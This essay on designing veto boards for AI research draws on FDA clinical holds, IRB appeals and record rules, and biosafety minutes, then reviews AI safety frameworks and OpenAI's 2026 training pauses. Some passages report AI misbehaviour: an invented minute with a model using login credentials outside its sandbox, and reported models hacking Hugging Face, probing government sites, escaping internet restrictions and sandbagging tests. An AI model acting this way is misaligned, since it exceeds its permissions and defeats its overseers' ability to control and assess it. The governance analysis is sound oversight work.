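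The FDA must try to settle the matter with the sponsor before ordering a hold, unless patients face an immediate and serious risk. At the drug centre, a manager at team-leader level or above must take part in that discussion, and staff must document it. Reviewers then make recommendations, and a team leader who disagrees with one files a separate review. The division director makes the decision and may not delegate it.

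The FDA can order a hold by telephone. The order identifies the studies it covers and briefly explains the reason for the hold. A full hold stops every trial under the application, while a partial hold stops only some trials or parts of a trial. The director must send a written explanation as soon as possible and within 30 days. The drug centre's letter must give the specific reasons and the steps the sponsor must take. It must label any other comments as "nonhold issues", so the sponsor knows which criticisms it must address before the trial can resume. A veto board should separate its reasons from its suggestions in the same way.

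The sponsor then sends a "complete response", which must address every deficiency in the letter but need not resolve them all, so reviewers cannot call it incomplete just because they find it unconvincing. If something is missing, the drug centre has 14 days to tell the sponsor. Once the response is complete, the FDA has 30 days to lift the hold or maintain it, with reasons in writing. Even if the FDA misses that deadline, the trial cannot resume until the agency notifies the sponsor, whereas a new trial may begin if the agency does not respond.

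A hold can last for months even if the FDA meets every deadline. Suppose the written reasons arrive on day 30 and the sponsor responds on day 60. On day 74 the FDA says the response is incomplete, and on day 84 the sponsor supplies the missing part. The FDA could take until day 114 to decide, and it might maintain the hold. Staff may also raise new deficiencies they find in the response. An AI developer's board could set shorter deadlines, perhaps two working days to check a response for completeness and ten to decide.

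### How often holds occur and how long they last

In fiscal year 2013 the FDA's drug centre received 1,410 new applications and put 125 of them, or 8.9 percent, on hold within 30 days. The most common reasons for a hold concerned the drug's chemistry and manufacture. The centre let more than half of the 125 proceed within a year.

Clinical Leader (2024) cites a study of 33 holds on cell and gene therapies from 2020 to 2022. The FDA lifted about 80 percent of them, after an average of 6.2 months, though some lasted more than 19 months. The average covers only the lifted holds, so it probably understates how long holds last. The study also included only holds that became public, which may not be typical.

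Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* (2023) reports that two members of Congress wrote to the FDA's biologics centre in March 2023, concerned that it was placing holds on some therapies over matters it could possibly have settled by discussion. According to the centre's own data, holds on cell and gene therapies had fallen by 52.3 percent from their peak, but this figure does not measure how many holds were avoidable.

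### Lifting a veto

The FDA usually leaves the decision to lift a hold to the division director who imposed it, or a designee. Who should lift a board's veto depends on the conditions in the notice. If the condition is a test result that a staff member can check, such as two failures or fewer in 1,000 runs, the chair could confirm the result and lift the veto without a meeting. If someone has to judge whether a new safeguard is good enough, the board should vote again under the rule it uses to approve research. Otherwise a proponent might need fewer votes to restart a dangerous project than to start it.

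The board can lift a veto in stages, as the FDA does when it replaces a full hold with a partial one. It might let engineers train a model to the next checkpoint and then stop for new tests. This limits the damage if the safeguard fails, but someone must make sure the engineers stop.

The procedure also needs a rule for vetoed projects that nobody tries to revive. If every trial under an application stays on hold for a year, the FDA may declare the application inactive. To resume, the sponsor must submit a new plan and normally wait 30 days while the FDA decides whether to impose another hold. A board could likewise require a new file once a veto has been in force for a year, because the old tests may no longer describe the model or its safeguards. The veto should not expire, because a proponent could then get around it by waiting.

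### Appeals

IRBs commonly hear appeals against their own decisions. Under Westcliff University's *Convened Review* (2023), an investigator has 30 days to appeal in writing and may attend the meeting where the board reconsiders. The board has 30 days to review the appeal and another 14 to announce the result, so the process can take 74 days. A single reviewer may reconsider a decision made by expedited review, but only the full board may reject the appeal.

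Commercial IRBs, which review studies for a fee, have similar rules. Advarra accepts written appeals. According to *Reconsiderations*, WCG lets investigators address the board in writing or in person, doesn't charge for the review, and gives requests the same priority as new projects. A fee or a long wait would discourage appeals from researchers with little money.

The board that issued the veto already knows the file and can quickly correct a factual mistake. But its members may be reluctant to admit a misjudgement, and appealing to them is little help if the complaint is that they were biased.

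An investigator cannot appeal an IRB's decision to the institution's officials, because section 46.112 forbids them to approve research that an IRB has not approved. Westcliff's policy states this expressly. The restriction helps avoid a conflict of interest, since the official who heard the appeal might also be responsible for bringing in the grant. Officials may still ask the IRB to reconsider, and they can give it new evidence.

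A fresh panel avoids both problems, but it gives a dangerous project a second chance at approval. The next table uses the same invented figures as the comparison of voting thresholds, for a board of seven on which three votes impose a veto. It assumes that the proponent appeals every veto and that whoever hears the appeal reconsiders the whole case.

| Who can lift the veto | False stops | Missed dangers | Loss if a missed danger costs 20 | Loss if it costs 100 |
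|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2.6% | 2.9% | 5.3 | 16.8 |
| A new panel of seven, where three votes keep the veto | 0.07% | 5.7% | 5.7 | 28.4 |
| A new panel of seven, where two votes keep the veto | 0.4% | 3.2% | 3.6 | 16.6 |
| One executive, who errs as often as an ordinary member | 0.3% | 32% | 32.3 | 160 |

A second panel that uses the same rule almost eliminates false stops but nearly doubles the missed dangers. If two votes on the second panel are enough to keep the veto, most of the reduction in false stops remains and few extra dangers are missed. The first panel's veto is evidence of danger, so the second panel should need less to confirm it. These effects would be smaller if both panels made the same mistakes.

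An outside body is even more independent, but slower. HHS's draft guidance *Research Involving Children as Subjects and Not Otherwise Approvable by an IRB* describes how an IRB can refer research on children to federal officials if it cannot approve the research itself. Because the IRB makes the referral, an investigator cannot use this route to challenge a board that simply thinks the study is bad.

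The FDA separates disputes about procedure from disputes about science. A sponsor that cannot get a meeting or a timely reply may go to an ombudsman, who investigates and tries to arrange a solution. In a scientific dispute, the sponsor can ask for a meeting with the responsible officials, bring its own consultants and suggest that the FDA invite outside experts. If a major question remains unresolved, the agency may consult one of its standing advisory committees.

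If the FDA wants to terminate an application altogether, it normally has to propose this in writing and give the sponsor 30 days to respond. If the FDA rejects the sponsor's explanation, the sponsor has 10 days to request a formal hearing. But if the trial poses an immediate and substantial danger, the FDA terminates the application at once and offers a hearing afterwards.

An AI developer could combine these routes. The proponent would first ask the board to correct errors or consider new evidence, and could then appeal once to a panel of people who took no part in the veto. Panel members should be drawn by lot from a standing list so that neither side can choose them. If the panel found a procedural fault, such as a missing quorum or an undeclared conflict of interest, it would send the case back for a new vote instead of approving the project itself. The veto would remain in force throughout,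 because otherwise a proponent could finish the research while the appeal was pending.

### Overrides at Axon and Merck KGaA

In the last row of the table, a single executive who can lift any veto brings the share of missed dangers back above 30 percent, even if the board is much more accurate. This suggests why it is dangerous to let someone above the board override its veto. The executive may have a bonus or a launch date at stake, which the calculation does not include.

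Axon's 2022 plan for Taser-equipped drones shows what can happen when a board can only advise. Axon set up its AI ethics board in 2018. According to IMD, a Swiss business school, the board at first worked closely with the company and prompted it to rethink several ventures. In spring 2022 a majority of the board voted against a limited pilot of Taser-equipped drones for police. A few weeks later, after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it was developing such drones, with real-time surveillance, to stop mass shootings in schools.

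The nine board members who resigned said they had urged Axon not to proceed, and they accused it of exploiting the shootings in Uvalde and Buffalo commercially. The board's vote had not stopped the project, but the public dispute led Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, to announce that the company was pausing it.

IMD reports that if leaders at Merck KGaA, a German pharmaceutical company, decide not to follow the advice of their digital ethics panel, they must explain the decision in writing. A similar rule at Axon would have required executives to answer the board's objections in writing. They might still have announced the drones, since the rule would not have let the board block the announcement and a few bland sentences could have satisfied it. IMD gives no example of an explanation written under Merck's rule, so it is hard to tell whether the rule has changed any decision.

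IMD argues that no business can give a veto to an advisory board made up mostly of outsiders. Meta's Oversight Board is a partial counterexample because its decisions on individual posts bind the company. However, those decisions cost Meta far less than cancelling a product would.

Some companies will insist on keeping the power to override a veto. They have a reasonable case if delay could lead to deaths, for example if a board blocked work on a defence against an attack already under way. A written override rule is better than an unwritten one. The rule could allow only the company's directors to override, by recorded vote, and require them to answer each of the board's reasons. It could also require them to wait five working days before the research starts, so that the board can reply. The directors should not be able to shorten the wait just to meet a launch date. Even with these limits,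 the company should state plainly in the charter that the board's decision is not final.

### Checking that the work has stopped

A proponent who disagrees with a veto is a poor choice to confirm that everyone is obeying it. The Common Rule's requirement for independent checks on some projects could help, as could section 46.109(g), which gives an IRB authority to observe the research or have a third party do so. But neither provision assigns anyone to confirm that work has stopped or sets a deadline for doing so.

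Under the drug regulations, a sponsor that finds its drug poses an unreasonable and significant risk must stop the affected trials as soon as possible, and no later than five working days after deciding to end them. It must notify the FDA, all the IRBs and every investigator who has ever taken part, account for all remaining stocks of the drug, and give the FDA a full report. FDA staff may inspect and copy the trial's records. If an investigator fails to keep records or make them available, the sponsor must stop sending that investigator the drug.

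Control over the drug supply makes a stop order much easier to enforce, and the nearest equivalent for AI research is control over computing power. The staff who run the computing cluster could end the listed jobs and withdraw the team's access to the model, then send the board confirmation and the system logs within 24 hours. These staff should not report to the proponent. They should also list every copy of the model's weights, because a team with a spare copy could continue elsewhere. A second, unannounced check a few weeks later would show whether the work had resumed.

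Some activity may have to continue because stopping it would cause harm. When the FDA puts an ongoing trial on hold, patients should come off the drug unless the agency specifically permits them to continue for their safety. A veto notice could make an exception for emergency measures, like the Common Rule's exception for immediate hazards to subjects. For instance, an engineer might need to run a vetoed model briefly to find out how it entered another company's network. The exception should require a report to the board within a day and should not cover work that merely improves the model.

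### Projects that move elsewhere

A team can obey a veto and still continue the project at another institution. Advarra requires anyone who takes a refused study to a second IRB to tell that board about the refusal. Federal regulation goes further for emergency studies that would enrol patients without their consent. If an IRB refuses one, the sponsor must promptly inform the FDA in writing. It must also inform investigators and other IRBs whom it asks to take part in, or review, the same study or a substantially equivalent one. The words "substantially equivalent" are worth copying, because a proponent can easily rename a project or change a minor detail.

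Most AI research has no such rule. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, a September 2026 study, followed papers after reviewers flagged them for ethics review at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference. ICLR publishes its reviews even for papers it rejects. The researchers collected 47,893 submissions and 185,194 reviews from 2021 to 2026 and found 2,498 flagged papers, of which 1,857 had been rejected or withdrawn.

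The researchers searched a public catalogue of papers for later versions, using titles, authors' names and distinctive terms from the abstracts. They read the 601 best matches and kept 446 that were clearly resubmissions. For each one, they compared the versions from before and after the flag, looking at the part of the research that had raised the concern.

| Change after the flag | Papers | Share |
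|---|---|---|
| None related to the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly wording, such as a longer discussion of harms | 153 | 34% |
| Both methods and procedures | 57 | 13% |
| Mainly procedures, such as consent or access to data | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly methods, such as data or experiments | 5 | 1% |

In 83 percent of cases, the authors left the flagged research unchanged. The researchers also read the full review histories of 25 papers and interviewed three authors. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left them out of the next version. One interviewee called review "an editorial process".

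An ethics flag is much weaker than a veto. In most of the 25 histories, only one reviewer raised the ethical concern while the others discussed technical problems, so authors may have had little reason to think the concern caused the rejection. Some flags may have been mistaken. The sample also leaves out authors who abandoned a project because of a flag, and the 446 resubmissions are only 24 percent of the flagged papers that ICLR rejected or authors withdrew. But some of the 76 papers with real changes may have changed for unrelated reasons.

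The study recommends that conferences require authors to disclose earlier flags in confidence when they resubmit a paper, and to say whether they changed the research or dispute the concern. An independent ethics reviewer could then examine the concern without telling the paper's other reviewers about the earlier reviews, scores or venue. This would let the other reviewers judge the paper for themselves and make a known problem less likely to be missed.

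Veto boards at different companies could exchange similar notices, limited to the type of research and the ground for the veto. The companies might refuse, because even a short notice could reveal what a competitor is working on. A company has less excuse for failing to share vetoes internally, where it can apply a veto to every team, subsidiary and contractor and require them to check a list of vetoed projects before starting similar work.

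## Records: what to write down, keep and publish

An appeal panel, a regulator or a new member has to rely on the board's file to learn why it stopped a project. Section 46.115 of the Common Rule lists what an IRB's file must contain. The Social Security Administration (SSA), one of the federal agencies that have adopted the rule, reproduces the list in SSA's *IRB Records*:

- every proposal the board reviewed, any scientific evaluations that came with it, approved sample consent forms, progress reports and reports of injuries to subjects
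- minutes of meetings
- records of continuing review, including the reason for continuing to review a study that would not otherwise need it
- all correspondence between the board and the investigators
- a list of members
- the board's written procedures
- statements of significant new findings that investigators gave to subjects
- the reason for any decision by an expedited reviewer that a study of a normally low-risk type carries more than minimal risk
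- the division of duties, if an outside organisation runs the board.

The parallel rule for drug and device trials, FDA's *IRB records*, specifies the member list in more detail. The list must give each member's degrees, relevant experience and any relationship with the institution, such as owning stock. An AI developer's list should also include stock ownership, since many of its board members may be shareholders.

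The item on correspondence covers only messages between the board and the investigators, but an executive who wants a project approved is more likely to write privately to a board member. A charter should require members to file any message about an open case, whoever sent it.

### How long to keep the file

An IRB must keep its records for at least three years. If a study goes ahead, the IRB must keep the records about it for at least three years after the study ends. One set of minutes often covers several studies. If a board reviewed two studies at the same meeting, and one ended in 2028 and the other in 2035, it must keep the part of the minutes about the second until 2038.

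A board may discard its file on a refused study after three years, because research that never started has no end date to count from. This is a poor rule for a veto body. A proponent could resubmit the project in the fourth year, when nobody might remember why the board refused it. Files on vetoed projects take up little space, so a board could reasonably keep them for as long as it exists. For approved AI research, the end of training is the wrong date to count from, because a company may use the model for years afterwards. The retention period could instead start when the company retires the last copy.

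Federal inspectors may examine and copy an IRB's records. If an institution or its IRB refuses to allow this, the FDA may decline to consider the study in support of a marketing application, so the drug's sponsor has a strong reason to choose a board that cooperates. A company board outside these rules has no inspector unless its charter provides for one.

The file also needs protection against later changes. The board's office can record a hash of each document, which is a short code computed from the contents that will almost certainly differ if anyone alters the document. Staff can recompute the code years later to check whether they have the version the board read.

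### What the minutes must show

Under section 46.115, minutes must be detailed enough to show who attended, what actions the board took, how many members voted for, voted against or abstained, and why the board required changes to research or refused it. They must also summarize any controverted issues, meaning points on which members disagreed during the meeting, and how these were resolved.

Regulators have cited boards for failures on most of these items. According to 2017 joint guidance on minutes from FDA and HHS, some boards had no minutes, and others recorded attendance wrongly, left it unclear what they had approved, or omitted the discussion of controverted issues. Some wrote only that a motion "passed unanimously", which doesn't show how many people voted or whether enough members were present for the vote to count.

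When one of the 15 members at a meeting has a conflict of interest, the guidance accepts this alternative way to record the vote: 14 voting (12 for, one against, one abstaining) and one recused. The minutes should name the recused member and give the reason. They must also name any consultants and guests, and should show which members joined by phone or video.

*IRB Meeting Minutes* (Bechert, 2018), a procedure for Florida State University, adds a separate count of members who attended the meeting but were out of the room for a particular vote. The minutes name these members, so a reader can notice if someone regularly steps out before difficult votes.

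The agencies expect the record of a disagreement to be a summary, not a transcript. Someone who was absent, such as the investigator or a regulator, should be able to use it to understand what the board reviewed and did. "The board discussed the risk of misuse" would not meet that standard. An adequate entry might read: "Two members doubted that the filter would stop reworded requests, because the team had tested only exact matches. The board required a test with 500 reworded requests." The second entry also shows the proponent which test to run.

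If a chair alone suspends a study between meetings, the guidance recommends that the chair report this to the next full meeting and that the minutes summarise the discussion. A provisional hold needs to be reported and minuted in the same way, even if the chair has already lifted it, or the record will omit stops that one person ordered.

No federal rule requires an IRB to approve its own minutes. At Florida State, staff revise them within two business days, the chair or the IRB's manager approves them, and members have seven days to review them. The university allows 21 days in total for the minutes to become available. Once the board has accepted them, nobody may alter them, "including a higher authority". That clause is worth copying. Twenty-one days is too long to wait for the record of a veto, so the secretary should read out the reasons and the vote before the meeting ends and complete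 the minutes later.

### Candour against accountability

Members may speak less freely if they expect outsiders to read what they said, but nobody can hold a board responsible for reasons it never wrote down. The drafter has to settle this conflict separately for votes, discussion, recordings, dissents and legal advice.

IRB minutes need not show how each member voted. Leaving this out protects members from retaliation but can hide bias. If members vote on signed ballots, the minutes can give the totals while the secretary keeps the ballots under seal. An appeal panel or outside inspector could open them to investigate an allegation of bias.

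For most purposes, a summary is better than a verbatim transcript, provided that members can correct it. A transcript prevents the chair from leaving out an awkward argument, but people who know that every word will be kept tend to make speeches or settle the matter in private beforehand. Transcripts are also hard to use. A 90-minute discussion at 150 words a minute produces 13,500 words, and the reason for the veto may take up 50 of them.

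Boards may record meetings to help the person writing the minutes, but they need not keep the recordings. The guidance recommends telling everyone present about the recording and how the board will use it. Deleting the recording once members have accepted the minutes helps them speak candidly, but it also destroys the best evidence of how the board works. Lidz and colleagues found that boards often skipped required topics, which they could not have learned from the minutes alone. A board could keep two recordings a year, chosen at random, for an outside reviewer.

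Dissents are the easiest records to justify keeping. NIH's *OHSR Information Sheets/Forms*, archived instructions for the agency's own IRBs, required a minority opinion whenever a vote was not unanimous. The opinion had to appear in the minutes or as an attachment, and to accompany the majority's decision when it went to officials for final approval. This shows officials who can still refuse an approved study the best argument for refusing it. The drawback is that a proponent can quote a dissent when appealing a veto, but this seems acceptable because the appeal panel ought to hear that argument anyway. Dissenting members should be able to leave their names off.

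Lawyers often prefer short minutes because of discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side can demand relevant documents from the other. Attorney-client privilege generally protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, but usually not ordinary business records, and inviting a lawyer to the meeting does not make the minutes privileged. A board can put legal advice in a separate memo and note in the minutes only that it received advice. The minutes should still include the board's reasons for accepting a risk. If someone later sues over an injury, a company with bare minutes will find it hard to show that the board considered the danger at all. Once a company expects a lawsuit, it must stop routine deletion of relevant records, including recordings.

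### Publishing biosafety minutes

US biosafety committees now have to publish their minutes. Outsiders used to have to ask for them, and sometimes there were none. GMWatch's *Breaches in biosafety approvals at major research universities* (2005) reports that Edward Hammond, who ran a group that sought controls on biological weapons, asked Tulane University for the minutes of its biosafety committee's last two meetings. Tulane, where scientists were developing vaccines against anthrax and plague, could not provide any. The committee's chairman said that members had conducted business by telephone and e-mail until 2004.

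The National Institutes of Health announced a stricter rule in March 2025. Under NIH's *FAQs About IBC Meetings and Minutes*, institutions must post the approved minutes of every meeting held on or after 1 June 2025 on a public website for at least five years. Older minutes remain available on request. NIH also began posting the committees' membership lists, according to Howard University's *NIH NOT-OD-25-082 Guidance June 1, 2025*.

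An institution may redact trade secrets, members' home addresses and details that would directly compromise security. It may not redact the names of members or lead researchers, or the organisms they use, if these are widely available elsewhere. The minutes need not attribute remarks to individuals, so the public can learn who sat on a committee without being told who asked which question. This is a sensible compromise between candour and accountability.

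Institutions took some time to adapt. WCG, a company that runs biosafety committees for institutions, posted its clients' minutes on its own site. NIH told the company that this did not meet the posting requirement, and in January 2026 *Public Posting of IBC Meeting Minutes on an Institutional Website* (Doyle, 2026) asked clients to supply their own web pages. The committee at the University of Pikeville in Kentucky approved a redaction policy only in April 2026 (UPIKE, *Minutes 28 April 2026*, 2026). Virginia Tech has its lawyers review minutes before posting them. A podcast from CITI Program, which trains research staff, discussed telling campus security about the rule, which suggests some concern for the people named in the minutes.

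Posted minutes can still omit the discussion and reasons behind a vote. Harvard's *November 2025 COMS Meeting Minutes* (2025) record that a committee approved one project by 17 votes to none, with one abstention. They also record that a member associated with the project returned after the vote, so a reader can see that the committee handled the conflict of interest properly. But they include no comments or questions from the committee and, in that entry, no reason for the abstention. Publication may encourage such brevity, but the minutes cannot show what members would have written in private.

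Gaps in the series also need an explanation. NIH's *Biosafety Committee Minutes Status* lists the meetings the agency's own committees cancelled, so that readers do not mistake a cancelled meeting for a missing record. Several committees did not meet in October or November 2025.

In August 2026 NIH proposed to replace its biosafety rules. The draft in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would require a committee to approve its minutes by its next meeting and post them immediately after approval. The present rule also requires immediate posting after approval but sets no deadline for approval, so a slow committee can delay publication. Institutions would also have to post reports of all laboratory incidents, including minor ones that they need not send to the agency, according to NIH's comparison of the old and new rules (2026). Comments closed on 19 October, and the policy would take effect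 six months after NIH publishes a final version.

The draft comes with a compulsory template for minutes. The template from NIH (2026) has fields for start and end times, the quorum, conflicts of interest, the risk discussion, the vote and any conditions. It also includes advice that committees have a formal way to check that researchers meet those conditions. Its sample motions are to approve a project, approve it with conditions or defer it. It has no sample motion to refuse a project and no field for dissent, so a veto body that adopted the template would need to add both.

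### Navaie's procedure for hazardous findings

Some findings are too dangerous to publish in full, but a company can also call a result dangerous because it is embarrassing or commercially valuable. In July 2026 Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University proposed a procedure for telling these cases apart. Navaie warns in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that without one, an exception for hazardous information "risks becoming a cover for selective opacity".

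A committee would meet for each proposed restriction and include at least the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no part in the study and an outside expert in the field. If the relevant knowledge was proprietary, a company could use its internal safety team instead of the outside expert, but it would still need a named outside reviewer for any claim that a method reduces the risk of catastrophic or deceptive failures. For claims that will be used to justify deployment or policy, Navaie requires a formal body like an IRB, with standing members and minutes.

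The committee would then complete and sign a template with five parts:

1. the threat: who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale
2. how plausible that misuse is and how much harm it could do
3. whether redaction, aggregation or controlled access would reduce the risk
4. the level of disclosure
5. a date or condition for considering wider release.

The researchers can choose among four levels of disclosure: publish everything, publish with redactions, share the sensitive parts only with vetted outsiders, or delay release and announce the delay. Any missing part of the template is a reason to refuse the restriction.

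The next record is an entry in a public log, with the level of disclosure, the kinds of material withheld, the date for reconsidering the decision and the names of the committee members who signed. Suppose a team finds prompts that reliably switch off a model's safeguards. The entry might show that the team is withholding the prompts, that vetted testers can see them, and that the committee will reconsider on 1 June 2027. Readers would then know what the published paper leaves out and whom to ask about it, without seeing the prompts.

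Anyone could use a public corrections channel to argue that the restriction was too broad, that the committee was not independent enough, or that the restriction had outlasted its date. A challenge would lead to a second review by a new committee, at least half of whose members took no part in the first decision. For the most consequential claims, the chair would also attest that the first committee had completed the template in good faith. Separately, journals and funders would randomly check published work.

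The signed template and the public log are the best parts of this design, because they show that a restriction exists without revealing what it protects. Other parts need work. The lead researcher sits on the committee, although an IRB would exclude a member with that conflict. Navaie sets no voting rule or deadline for a decision. A second committee of four could include two people from the first, who could defend their own decision. Nothing happens automatically on the reconsideration date, so a restriction could continue until an outsider complained.

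Refusing a restriction because its form is incomplete is also risky, since nobody can take back a published method. A drafter could require a short provisional hold on publication while the committee completes the form. Sometimes even the log would reveal too much. If a company logged that it had withheld an attack on a named encryption standard, attackers would know where to look. The company could log a broader category instead and let an outsider with clearance read the full entry.

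Navaie calls the whole code a proposal and "not a validated intervention". He tested a related scoring system on eight published papers. Two coders scored the same three of these papers and agreed on 83 percent of the scores. This suggests people can apply the system fairly consistently, but he did not test whether committees would restrict the right findings.

### A specimen minute

The invented minute below fits on one page. Under the company's charter, the board has seven members, four members make a quorum, and three votes can stop a project.

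| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case | 2027-014: further training of coding model K. Proponent: R. Silva |
| Provisional hold | On-call safety officer ordered it on 8 March 2027 at 16:20; expiry 11 March at 16:20 |
| Meeting | 10 March 2027, 14:00 to 15:25, by video |
| Present | Okafor (chair, law), Adeyemi (ethics, outside member), Walsh (teacher, outside member), Lindqvist (machine learning), Mehta (security), Romero (biosecurity), Tanaka (machine learning) |
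| Recusal | Tanaka supervises the proponent. She left at 14:03, before the case began, and returned at 15:18. Six members remained, so the board kept its quorum |
| Evidence | Test report, 300 transcripts and the proponent's reply, with hashes on file. Mehta read the nine flagged transcripts and 30 others. Silva answered questions from 14:20 to 14:45, then left |
| Finding | At checkpoint 6, the model used login details from outside its sandbox in 9 of 300 tasks. The trigger agreed before training was 7 |
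| Controverted issue | In three of the nine tasks, staff had left the login file readable by mistake. One member would have excluded these, leaving six. Others replied that the model had no permission to use the file and that the board should not reinterpret a trigger after a bad result. The board settled the issue by vote |
| Decision | Veto on training model K, or any copy, beyond checkpoint 6. The team may analyse existing logs |
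| Vote at 15:10 | 6 voting: 4 for the veto, 1 against, 1 abstaining. 1 recused |
| Reasons | Charter ground 3, evidence of new danger. Nobody has explained the behaviour, and more training could strengthen it. Engineers can resume from the checkpoint |
| Dissent | "The file error explains a third of the cases. Extending the hold for a retest would have been enough." The member asked not to be named |
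| Condition for lifting | Staff outside the team correct the file error and test checkpoint 6 on 1,000 fresh tasks. If 18 or fewer show the behaviour, the chair lifts the veto; otherwise the board meets again |
| Review date | 24 March 2027, even if the retest is unfinished |
| Notice | Chair to telephone Silva today. Written notice, and confirmation from computing staff that training has stopped, due by noon on 11 March |
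| Signed | Okafor and the secretary, 11 March 2027 |

The condition is stricter than the original trigger so that a model that hasn't improved is unlikely to pass. If the board had asked for another 300 tasks and allowed up to six bad results, a model that still misbehaved 3 percent of the time would pass about one retest in five. With 1,000 tasks and a limit of 18, it would pass only about one in 100, and a model that misbehaved 1 percent of the time would fail fewer than one in 100. The secretary can attach this calculation so that nobody later thinks the limit was arbitrary.

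If the company publishes its minutes, it could redact the details of the test tasks, because a future model might learn them from the public copy. It would have little reason to hide the vote, the dissent or the review date.

### Yearly counts

Few outsiders will read a year's minutes, and a company may refuse to publish them. A short table of counts reveals much less about the research but still gives outsiders some basis for judging the board. The figures here are invented.

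| Count for the year | Example | What an outsider can look for |
|---|---|---|
| Cases opened, by route | 64: 52 submissions, 5 test thresholds, 3 referrals by members, 3 staff concerns, 1 outside complaint | No staff concerns for several years may mean that staff do not trust the process |
| Provisional holds | 6, for 17 days in total; the longest lasted 5 days | Long holds can work as vetoes without a vote |
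| Projects withdrawn after the board objected | 7 | Many withdrawals and no vetoes suggest that the board works by informal pressure |
| Vetoes | 4 | A number near zero needs an explanation |
| Reversals on appeal | 1 of 2 appeals | Frequent reversals suggest false stops or faulty procedure |
| Overrides | 0 of 4 vetoes | Any override shows that the board's decisions are not final |
| Serious incidents in approved projects | 0 of 53 | Incidents may be missed dangers |

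The number of vetoes means little without counts of the body's other decisions. Stanford's panel, for example, supported every project in its first year, but it first sent many of them back to the researchers.

Small numbers also limit what anyone can conclude. By the rule of three, 53 approvals without a serious incident are compatible with an incident rate of nearly 6 percent, and some harms take longer than a year to appear. One reversal in two appeals could easily be chance. Outsiders can learn more by combining several years of figures, if the company keeps its definitions the same.

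A board could make its published figures look better by leaving out awkward cases. To prevent this, its office should enter every case in a numbered register when it arrives, including those it rejects as outside its scope. An outside inspector can then check the published totals against the register and ask about any missing number.

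## What AI developers have written down, and how the 2026 training pauses were decided

Federal regulation gives an IRB the power to refuse a study. When an AI company stops a training run or holds back a model, it normally acts under a safety framework it wrote itself. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. Each describes capabilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards the company intends to have ready before a model has those capabilities.

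Management made the final decisions under earlier versions of all three companies' frameworks. In the versions from early 2025, Anthropic gave these decisions to its chief executive and a designated officer, and Google's internal councils decided whether to approve a response plan. OpenAI's framework was tested harder than the other two in 2026, because the company invoked it when it paused work on its Astra model.

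### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only "severe harm", which means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model that breaks into one company's servers would probably not qualify, though OpenAI has other safeguards for lesser dangers. The framework tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

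Each kind has a High threshold and, above it, a Critical one. A model with High capability makes an existing danger significantly worse, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-protected computer systems. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases such a model. A Critical model creates a new kind of danger. In cybersecurity, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards during the development of a Critical model too, even if it never plans to release it.

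The review starts with automated tests. Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of company leaders from different departments. The group can find that the model has crossed a threshold or that it hasn't, or ask experts to study it more closely. If the group finds that the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report and the group judges whether the safeguards are good enough.

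| Question | OpenAI's rule | Where it stops short |
|---|---|---|
| Who can start a review? | OpenAI reviews every frontier model it plans to release, and internal AI agents that substantially extend what AI can do. Any employee can report a suspected violation | A report leads to an investigation. The clause gives the employee no power to stop work in the meantime |
| What evidence does it need? | Test results, the ways severe harm could occur, how well each safeguard works, the remaining risk and any known limitations | It sets no general figure for how much remaining risk is acceptable |
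| Who decides? | The advisory group recommends, OpenAI's leadership decides, and the board of directors' Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions | The group has no outside members |
| Can the reviewers bind management? | No. Leadership can reject their recommendations | Outside experts may give the group an opinion, but only if it asks for one |
| What goes on record? | Relevant reports to the group, and the group's decision and reasoning | The clause on records does not mention leadership's reasons |
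| What does OpenAI publish? | For major releases, the tests it ran and its reasons for releasing the model | It may redact or summarise these. The clause does not cover decisions about training |

The Safety Advisory Group is an advisory panel by the test in section 46.112, which bars officials from approving what an IRB has refused. After reading a Safeguards Report, the group can recommend release, ask for more evaluation, or find the safeguards inadequate and suggest better ones or different conditions. It must also try to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". This should reduce unnecessary stops, but a member who thinks no available safeguard would be enough has no standard way to propose a plain refusal.

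The rules on evidence are stricter. Staff must test a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests, give it the best available tools, and treat the result as a lower bound on what it can do. If a model may be underperforming on purpose, they must find a way around this or assume a high estimate of its real ability. This is a sensible response to models that recognise tests, provided someone notices the possible underperformance.

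The framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change. Its safeguards must remain stronger than the competitor's. This rule has some logic, since a safeguard prevents less harm when attackers can use another company's model. But it also means that a project that failed a review could pass a later one without having been made safer.

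The rule on Critical models is the closest thing to an automatic veto in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. A test result can trigger the halt without a vote. However, OpenAI writes the standard for ending the halt, and its leadership decides whether the safeguards meet it. Requiring an outside body to approve the standard would make the rule much stronger.

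### OpenAI's pauses from July to September 2026

OpenAI paused parts of its research several times after its models hacked Hugging Face in July. It described the earlier pauses in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) and *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026). IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) and Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) cover the September pause.

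| | After the Hugging Face hack | August | September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The hack | The hack, and tests that could not rule out a Critical cyber capability in Astra | An agent in a training run got past OpenAI's internet restrictions |
| What stopped | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Astra work that did not meet new security controls, two weeks of reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, and the largest planned run | Training, evaluation and tool-based use of the most capable models |
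| What continued | Runs without those abilities | Customer products, other research, smaller training runs, and Astra work that met the controls | Product releases |
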